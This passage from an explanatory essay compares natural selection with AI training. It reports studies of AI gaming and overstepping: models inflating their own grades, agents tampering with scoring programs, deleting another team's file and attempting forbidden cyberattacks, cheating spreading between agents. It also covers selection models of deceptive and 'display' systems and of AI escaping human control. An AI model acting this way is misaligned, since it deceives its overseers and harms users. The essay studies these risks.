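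*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that researchers should mostly stop using analogies between evolution and AI training. Researchers can now study how trained AI systems behave in new conditions and measure reward hacking directly. Relying on evolution instead would be as absurd as estimating the casualties of a current war from the average of past wars when reports from that war are available. The essay still accepts that evolution shows a mismatch is possible. This is a reasonable limit on the analogy, since a single case can prove that something can happen but not how often it will.

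### Does harmful reward-seeking correct itself?

Animals seem to be partly protected against wireheading, which means obtaining the reward signal without the outcome it tracks. Tomasik (2014) gives several reasons why it is rare. Most animals don't know how to fake their rewards. If a drug is common enough in their environment, selection favours those that find it less rewarding. Boredom and fullness also stop an animal from pursuing one source of reward until it dies.

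An animal or machine that understands wireheading may also reject it because it would not serve its present goals. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping a greenhouse warm and considers rewriting its program so that it always registers the maximum reward. It would accept the plan if it judged it by the reward it would register afterwards, but it would refuse if it judged the plan by its present goal, because it would foresee a cold greenhouse. Tomasik expects advanced AIs to judge such plans by their present goals, but he calls his argument speculative and mentions having heard of AIs that did wirehead.

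Such an AI would protect its goal whether or not the goal was good. If its developers had mistakenly given it the goal of keeping the thermometer warm, it would heat the thermometer rather than fake its reward. Selection can also be very slow to provide protection, as the Swedish figures for substance abuse suggest.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen describes selection as a backstop for faster but less reliable learning. He compares it to bankruptcy. A firm makes millions of decisions, and going bankrupt doesn't reveal which were wrong, so firms rely on quicker measures, such as daily users. These measures can mislead a firm for years, but no firm can survive indefinitely without money.

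AI researchers have deliberately built the same arrangement. Branwen describes work by Max Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), who trained 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game *Quake*. Each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as taking a flag. After sets of matches, the program replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including their reward settings, so an agent that collected points but lost matches would eventually disappear.

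The backstop worked there because every match had a clear winner and the program could copy agents accurately. Branwen thinks companies improve much less than species do because they can't copy themselves accurately. Developers can copy an AI perfectly, but they often have no measure of success as clear as the result of a match. An AI that convinces its evaluators it did well may get the same reward as one that actually did well. Selection on animals doesn't have this weakness because it depends on how many offspring they actually have.

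The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller points out that animals have many specialised rewards, for feeding, mating, avoiding predators and so on, instead of one general desire for fitness. An animal can't learn whom to mate with from how its grandchildren turn out, so it needs inherited preferences. These preferences also have to resist exploitation by parasites, rivals and the animal itself. Miller expects that AI will need several kinds of safeguard too, and doubts that a single clever reward function would be enough.

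Miller also warns that today's animals are the survivors of an enormous number of failures. Humanity may not get many attempts with a very powerful AI. The number of failures doesn't measure how hard the problem is for an engineer, though, because selection works by trial and error even on problems that an engineer would find easy.

### What correction costs

Haldane showed in 1957 that the number of deaths needed to replace one variant with another hardly depends on how harmful the old one is. In the one-copy model, with a constant population of N animals and weak selection, the total loss is about

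D ≈ N × ln(p_t / p_0)

where p_0 and p_t are the starting and final shares of the better variant. Raising it from 1 to 99 per cent costs 4.6 times the population size. For 10,000 mice, that means about 46,000 early deaths or missing births. A less harmful reward kills fewer mice in each generation, but it persists for more generations.

The nearest equivalents in AI development are failed training runs and withdrawn models. These can be expensive, but they needn't kill anyone if developers find the fault before release. One failure can also be enough to correct the fault, because a developer who understands it can rewrite the reward function immediately. However, developers usually have to notice and understand a fault before they can correct it, while natural selection can act without anyone doing so.

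| | Natural selection | AI training and redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One round per generation, about 25 years in humans | Many updates during one training run; redesign between models |
| Information per update | Limited by differences in survival and reproduction | Rich when copying text; as little as one bit per attempt when a reward marks only success or failure |
| Source of correction | Fewer descendants | A score that developers choose and can revise |
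| Can the agent outpace it? | Humans can, through culture and technology | Harder during training; possible after release |

Pope estimates that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection completes a single round. Selection also supplies little information in each round. If one animal in 16 survives to breed, choosing the survivor provides at most four bits, or four yes-or-no answers. This limit applies to a single asexual lineage, and sexual populations can exceed it by combining useful variants from different parents.

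Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with gradient descent, which calculates a separate adjustment for each of billions of weights. But a reward that records only whether a long task succeeded provides at most one bit of information, however many weights change. Gradients still help to use that bit efficiently. In tests on Atari video games that Branwen cites, learning by gradients needed only a third to a tenth as much play as an evolutionary method.

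Evolutionary lag matters so much for people because they can change their surroundings faster than selection can respond. Pope attributes this speed to culture. He calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned reached the next. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls his account of evolutionary history misleading. However culture arose, inventions now spread within a human generation.

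During training, developers control most of an AI's environment and can stop the run. After release, the AI may act many times before anyone notices a mistake and retrains it. This delay is tolerable for most mistakes, just as a mouse can learn from eating one bad berry. *Reward Function Design* singles out two plans for which correction would come too late: the AI copying itself out of its developers' control, and the AI editing its own reward function.

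## Experiments and models with artificial agents

Researchers have recently measured directly how artificial agents respond to faulty rewards, and have calculated it in small examples. Some of this work uses language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Researchers have also begun to model selection among AI systems, in which people copy the systems that score well and drop the others.

### A useful step that becomes the goal

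A reward for an intermediate step can help an agent that has little time to learn, as it did for Singh and colleagues' thirsty foragers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a similar reward can make an agent perform very badly even if it learns perfectly.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward and has only a small chance, ε, of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it gets a reward of −1 at every step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives it a large reward, M, and sends it back to the common state.

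If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. An agent that keeps moving therefore earns (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97, per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the terminal goal. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

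(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is the degree of conflation. The table measures value relative to the common state and sets β at 3 per cent.

| State | True reward | Value | Conflated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

Under the conflated reward, staying at the instrumental goal yields 1.94 per step, while the round trip yields (1.94 + 99.97)/102, or about 1.00. A perfect learner therefore stays, and its true reward falls from 0.97 to −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

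Developers can introduce this error when they infer a reward function from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy them, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. A common method assumes that choices reflect only immediate reward. If people also consider where each option leads, the method can infer value instead of reward. In the three-state example, when people compare single steps and judge the future correctly, the inferred reward is the value plus a constant, and the agent gets stuck.

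Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely revisit the most rewarding states but can stay in useful, unrewarding ones. They proved this only for their example, and they acknowledge that real reward functions are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. The failure also depends on rewarding the agent for every step it spends at the instrumental goal. If the agent received the extra reward only on arrival, it would gain nothing by staying. Thirst in animals works a little like this, because water becomes less rewarding once they have drunk enough.

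### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, direct control over their own reward. They trained the models on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run reused 100 examples over 500 rounds.

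In the "Control" condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of controlling the reward.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Models in the Selfgrade condition graded themselves above their accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

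Models in the Honest condition also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap on that task. The outside score measured the overlap in wording with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly on this measure, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from the scoring method. On the other two tasks, the Honest models hardly overrated themselves.

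The models could gain little reward by improving their answers, because a bad answer with a top grade earned the full reward. If honest work earns 0.2, a false top grade earns an extra 0.8 every time. But a model can learn to inflate its grades and still do the task. Mistral got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

This is a clear case of wireheading, but Africa and Ting built the shortcut into the experiment, much as Olds and Milner gave their rats a lever, so it doesn't show how often a model would find one by itself. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

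### How often released models cheat

Released models seldom control their reward so directly, but they do cheat on tasks. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a task's checks without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by AI agents, with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. One agent, asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

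| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

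The rates differ by a factor of nearly 80, so current training methods do not inevitably produce frequent cheating. Small differences are less informative because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario.

The table doesn't show why some models cheat less. Gemini 4 Neon cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google may have corrected the fault, but the two models probably differ in many other ways, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. To measure the effect of a correction, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in that correction and give both the same test.

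A developer can also correct one kind of cheating and leave others. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train a model specifically to pass them. But the UK's AI Security Institute found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of the best model in the table, attempted forbidden cyberattacks more often than older OpenAI models.

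Measured rates also depend on how well researchers detect cheating. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI used a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' reasoning and actions. The report treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a judge.

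Training can make cheating worse if nobody detects it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that successful cheating during training reinforces the habit.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions accepted any work that passed the visible tests, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

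Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

A cheating agent can pass its method to its neighbours straight away, so the method can survive after someone shuts the agent down, whereas a mouse's learned habits die with her. Clearing the shared record may not stop the cheating. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen only an empty record. Restarting the agents from their original weights would probably remove the habit, since they learned it from messages rather than from training, but natural selection has no equivalent way to reset an animal.

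### Selection for passing the test

Developers also copy whole models, build new models from old ones, reuse training data, and drop models that score badly. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates this process to see when harmful traits spread because they look good on a test.

Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", meaning anything that influences its behaviour. Each belief has a test signal (how good it looks to an evaluator) and a true value (how good its effects are). Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. The correlation ρ measures how closely signal and value agree across all beliefs.

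The test draws on some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score, F, is the average of their signals. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

exp(βF)

where β is now the strength of selection. If one model scores 0.1 more than another, it is 1.1 times as likely to be copied when β is 1, and 4.5 times as likely when β is 15. Offspring are exact copies in some simulations, while in others mutation swaps some of their beliefs for new ones.

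A harmful reward lowers the fitness of the animal that carries it, but in this simulation a belief's true value has no direct effect on copying. Selection acts against a deceptive belief only if the evaluator can detect a flaw in it. Deceptive beliefs had disappeared by the end when signal and value were perfectly correlated, but rose from an expected 25 per cent of all beliefs at the start to about 35 per cent when the two were uncorrelated.

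Without mutation, copies of a few early models took over the population, and all their beliefs became fixed, meaning that every model had them. A deceptive belief could therefore become fixed just because it was in a model with many good ones. Similarly, in asexual organisms, a harmful gene can spread along with a useful one. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the number of deceptive beliefs that became fixed varied between runs. Stronger selection fixed beliefs faster but hardly changed the final share of deceptive ones.

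Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: good beliefs that tested well, roughly neutral ones, and harmful ones that tested well. When 10 per cent came from the harmful cluster, about 32 per cent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Comparing these two figures overstates the increase, because the second also counts neutral-cluster beliefs with slightly negative value. With mutation, strong selection raised test scores by 38 per cent compared with exact copying, but the models' true value was slightly lower than under weak selection.

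Several remedies failed or had drawbacks when Eicher tried them separately. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value by 0.060. Gradually improving the evaluator, so that signal and value agreed more closely, cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores by 0.101. Only a combination of updated tests, a better evaluator and mutation reduced deception and raised true value without lowering scores. Deception fell by 8.7 percentage points and true value rose by 0.122. Eicher concludes that the combination also raised scores, but the results show no significant change in them.

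The combination reduced deception but didn't eliminate it. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Mutation matters because it supplies alternatives, as it does in animals. The other two measures have no close parallel in nature, because they require someone who can tell good effects from bad and wants to change the test. Improving the evaluator is probably the hardest part.

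### The cost of departing from the best mixture

Selection among AI systems can also favour a mixture of behaviours. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes many copies of an agent that all face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80 per cent of generations, people reward the copies that completed the task, and in the other 20 per cent they reward those that followed the rule. Each rewarded copy produces m new copies, and the rest produce none.

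A single copy has the best chance of reward if it always does the task. But if every copy does so, the whole lineage disappears the first time people reward good conduct, after five generations on average. If p is the frequency with which people reward the task and f is the share of copies that do it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p, so the fastest-growing lineage has 80 per cent of its copies do the task. Any other share reduces the growth rate by

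p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

which Brennan and colleagues call growth regret.

| Share of copies that do the task | Growth regret per generation | Typical size after 100 generations, compared with the best lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 100% |
| 85% | 0.009 | 41% |
| 90% | 0.044 | 1.2% |
| 100% | infinite | almost certainly extinct |

For small differences, growth regret works like a selection coefficient. A lineage with a regret of 0.009 would take about 1,000 generations to fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which takes three months to a year according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026). Selection alone would therefore need at least 250 years to make a change that a developer might make in one cycle.

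As in animals, a lineage that grows steadily can outgrow one with a higher average number of offspring, but here the result depends on all copies facing the same conditions. If each customer judged a copy independently, the lineage would grow fastest when every copy always did the task. If copies shared the same conditions only half the time, it would grow fastest when they did the task 88 per cent of the time.

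The best mixture for growth also may not be the best conduct, because it matches whatever people reward, including bad behaviour they reward by mistake. In a test that rewards only finished tasks, selection favours copies that always do the task, even though such a lineage would soon die out among people who sometimes reward good conduct. Brennan and colleagues find that an agent can learn the right mixture from human rewards, but later training on such a test can undo what it learned.

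### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao ask whether selection would favour AI systems that help people even when helping uses resources the systems could have spent copying themselves. In their model, a lineage consists of many running instances of an AI system. An "aligned" instance spends part of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on copying itself. Occasionally a shock, such as a hardware failure, hits every instance in a lineage at once, and people may help restore the lineage.

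The letters p, r, s and B have new meanings here:

- c is the share of its normal output of new copies that an aligned instance gives up.
- p is the chance of a shock in each generation.
- s is the chance that people support an aligned instance. They support a self-directed one with chance 1 − s.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two chances, so it measures how well people target their support.
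- B is the reward that a supported instance gets in normal times, as a share of normal output.
- h_H is the number of copies that human help restores after a shock, and h_A is the number that the lineage restores by itself.

An aligned instance therefore expects to gain rB more than a self-directed one in normal times, and to lose c. Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1 gives the share of aligned behaviour, f*, that makes a lineage grow fastest, provided that people restore at least some copies:

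1. If s = 1/2, so that people support both kinds equally, f* = 0.
2. If s > 1/2 and rB ≥ c, f* = 1.
3. If s > 1/2 and rB < c,

f* = p[1 + (1 − s)B]/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

Selection favours full alignment if targeted rewards make up for what is lost by helping. If they don't, selection can still favour some alignment as insurance, because people are more likely to restore helpful instances after a shock. The first term is the value of this insurance. The second term lowers that value to account for human help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third lowers it to account for the lineage's ability to recover alone.

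Suppose helping costs 10 per cent of output, shocks occur in 2 per cent of generations, and people target their support with 95 per cent accuracy. Then c = 0.10, p = 0.02, s = 0.95 and r = 0.90. People pay a reward of 5 per cent, so B = 0.05, and the lineage can restore one-twentieth as many copies as people can. The expected gain from rewards, rB, is 0.045, which is less than c. The three terms are 0.365, 0.054 and 0.054, so

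f* = 0.365 − 0.054 − 0.054 ≈ 0.26

The fastest-growing lineage therefore helps people about a quarter of the time. With no reward in normal times, that share would fall to 9 per cent. With a reward of 12 per cent, rB would be 0.108 and selection would favour full alignment. If the lineage's own ability to recover rose to about 28 per cent of what people provide, the original reward of 5 per cent would no longer sustain any alignment.

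The condition rB ≥ c in Lo and Zhao's model resembles Hamilton's rule, rb > c, where r is relatedness. In their model, r instead measures how accurately people direct their support. People could raise this accuracy by evaluating AI systems better, whereas they can't easily change relatedness. Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI systems, and companies' decisions may affect which systems get copied in ways the model leaves out.

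### Penalties that favour pretence

Developers could refuse to copy systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty on the number of copies, and add "display" systems, which only look aligned, and "escape" systems, which copy themselves outside human control. In their example, evaluators misjudge ordinary aligned and self-directed systems 10 per cent of the time. Real alignment reduces output by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent.

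| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Display | Escape | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Aligned |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

The numbers measure growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed system. Real alignment does best only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A heavier penalty also hurts aligned systems, because evaluators sometimes punish them by mistake, and this makes display the better strategy. With perfect evaluators, aligned systems would never be penalised, so raising the penalty wouldn't give display an advantage.

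Even successful control may not last. Suppose developers stop selecting for alignment, people then support all systems equally, and shocks are rare. If helping reduces a system's output by 5 per cent and a human generation spans 50 AI generations, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within one human generation. Developers could prevent this by continuing to select for alignment or by retraining the systems, but only while they still control which systems get copied.
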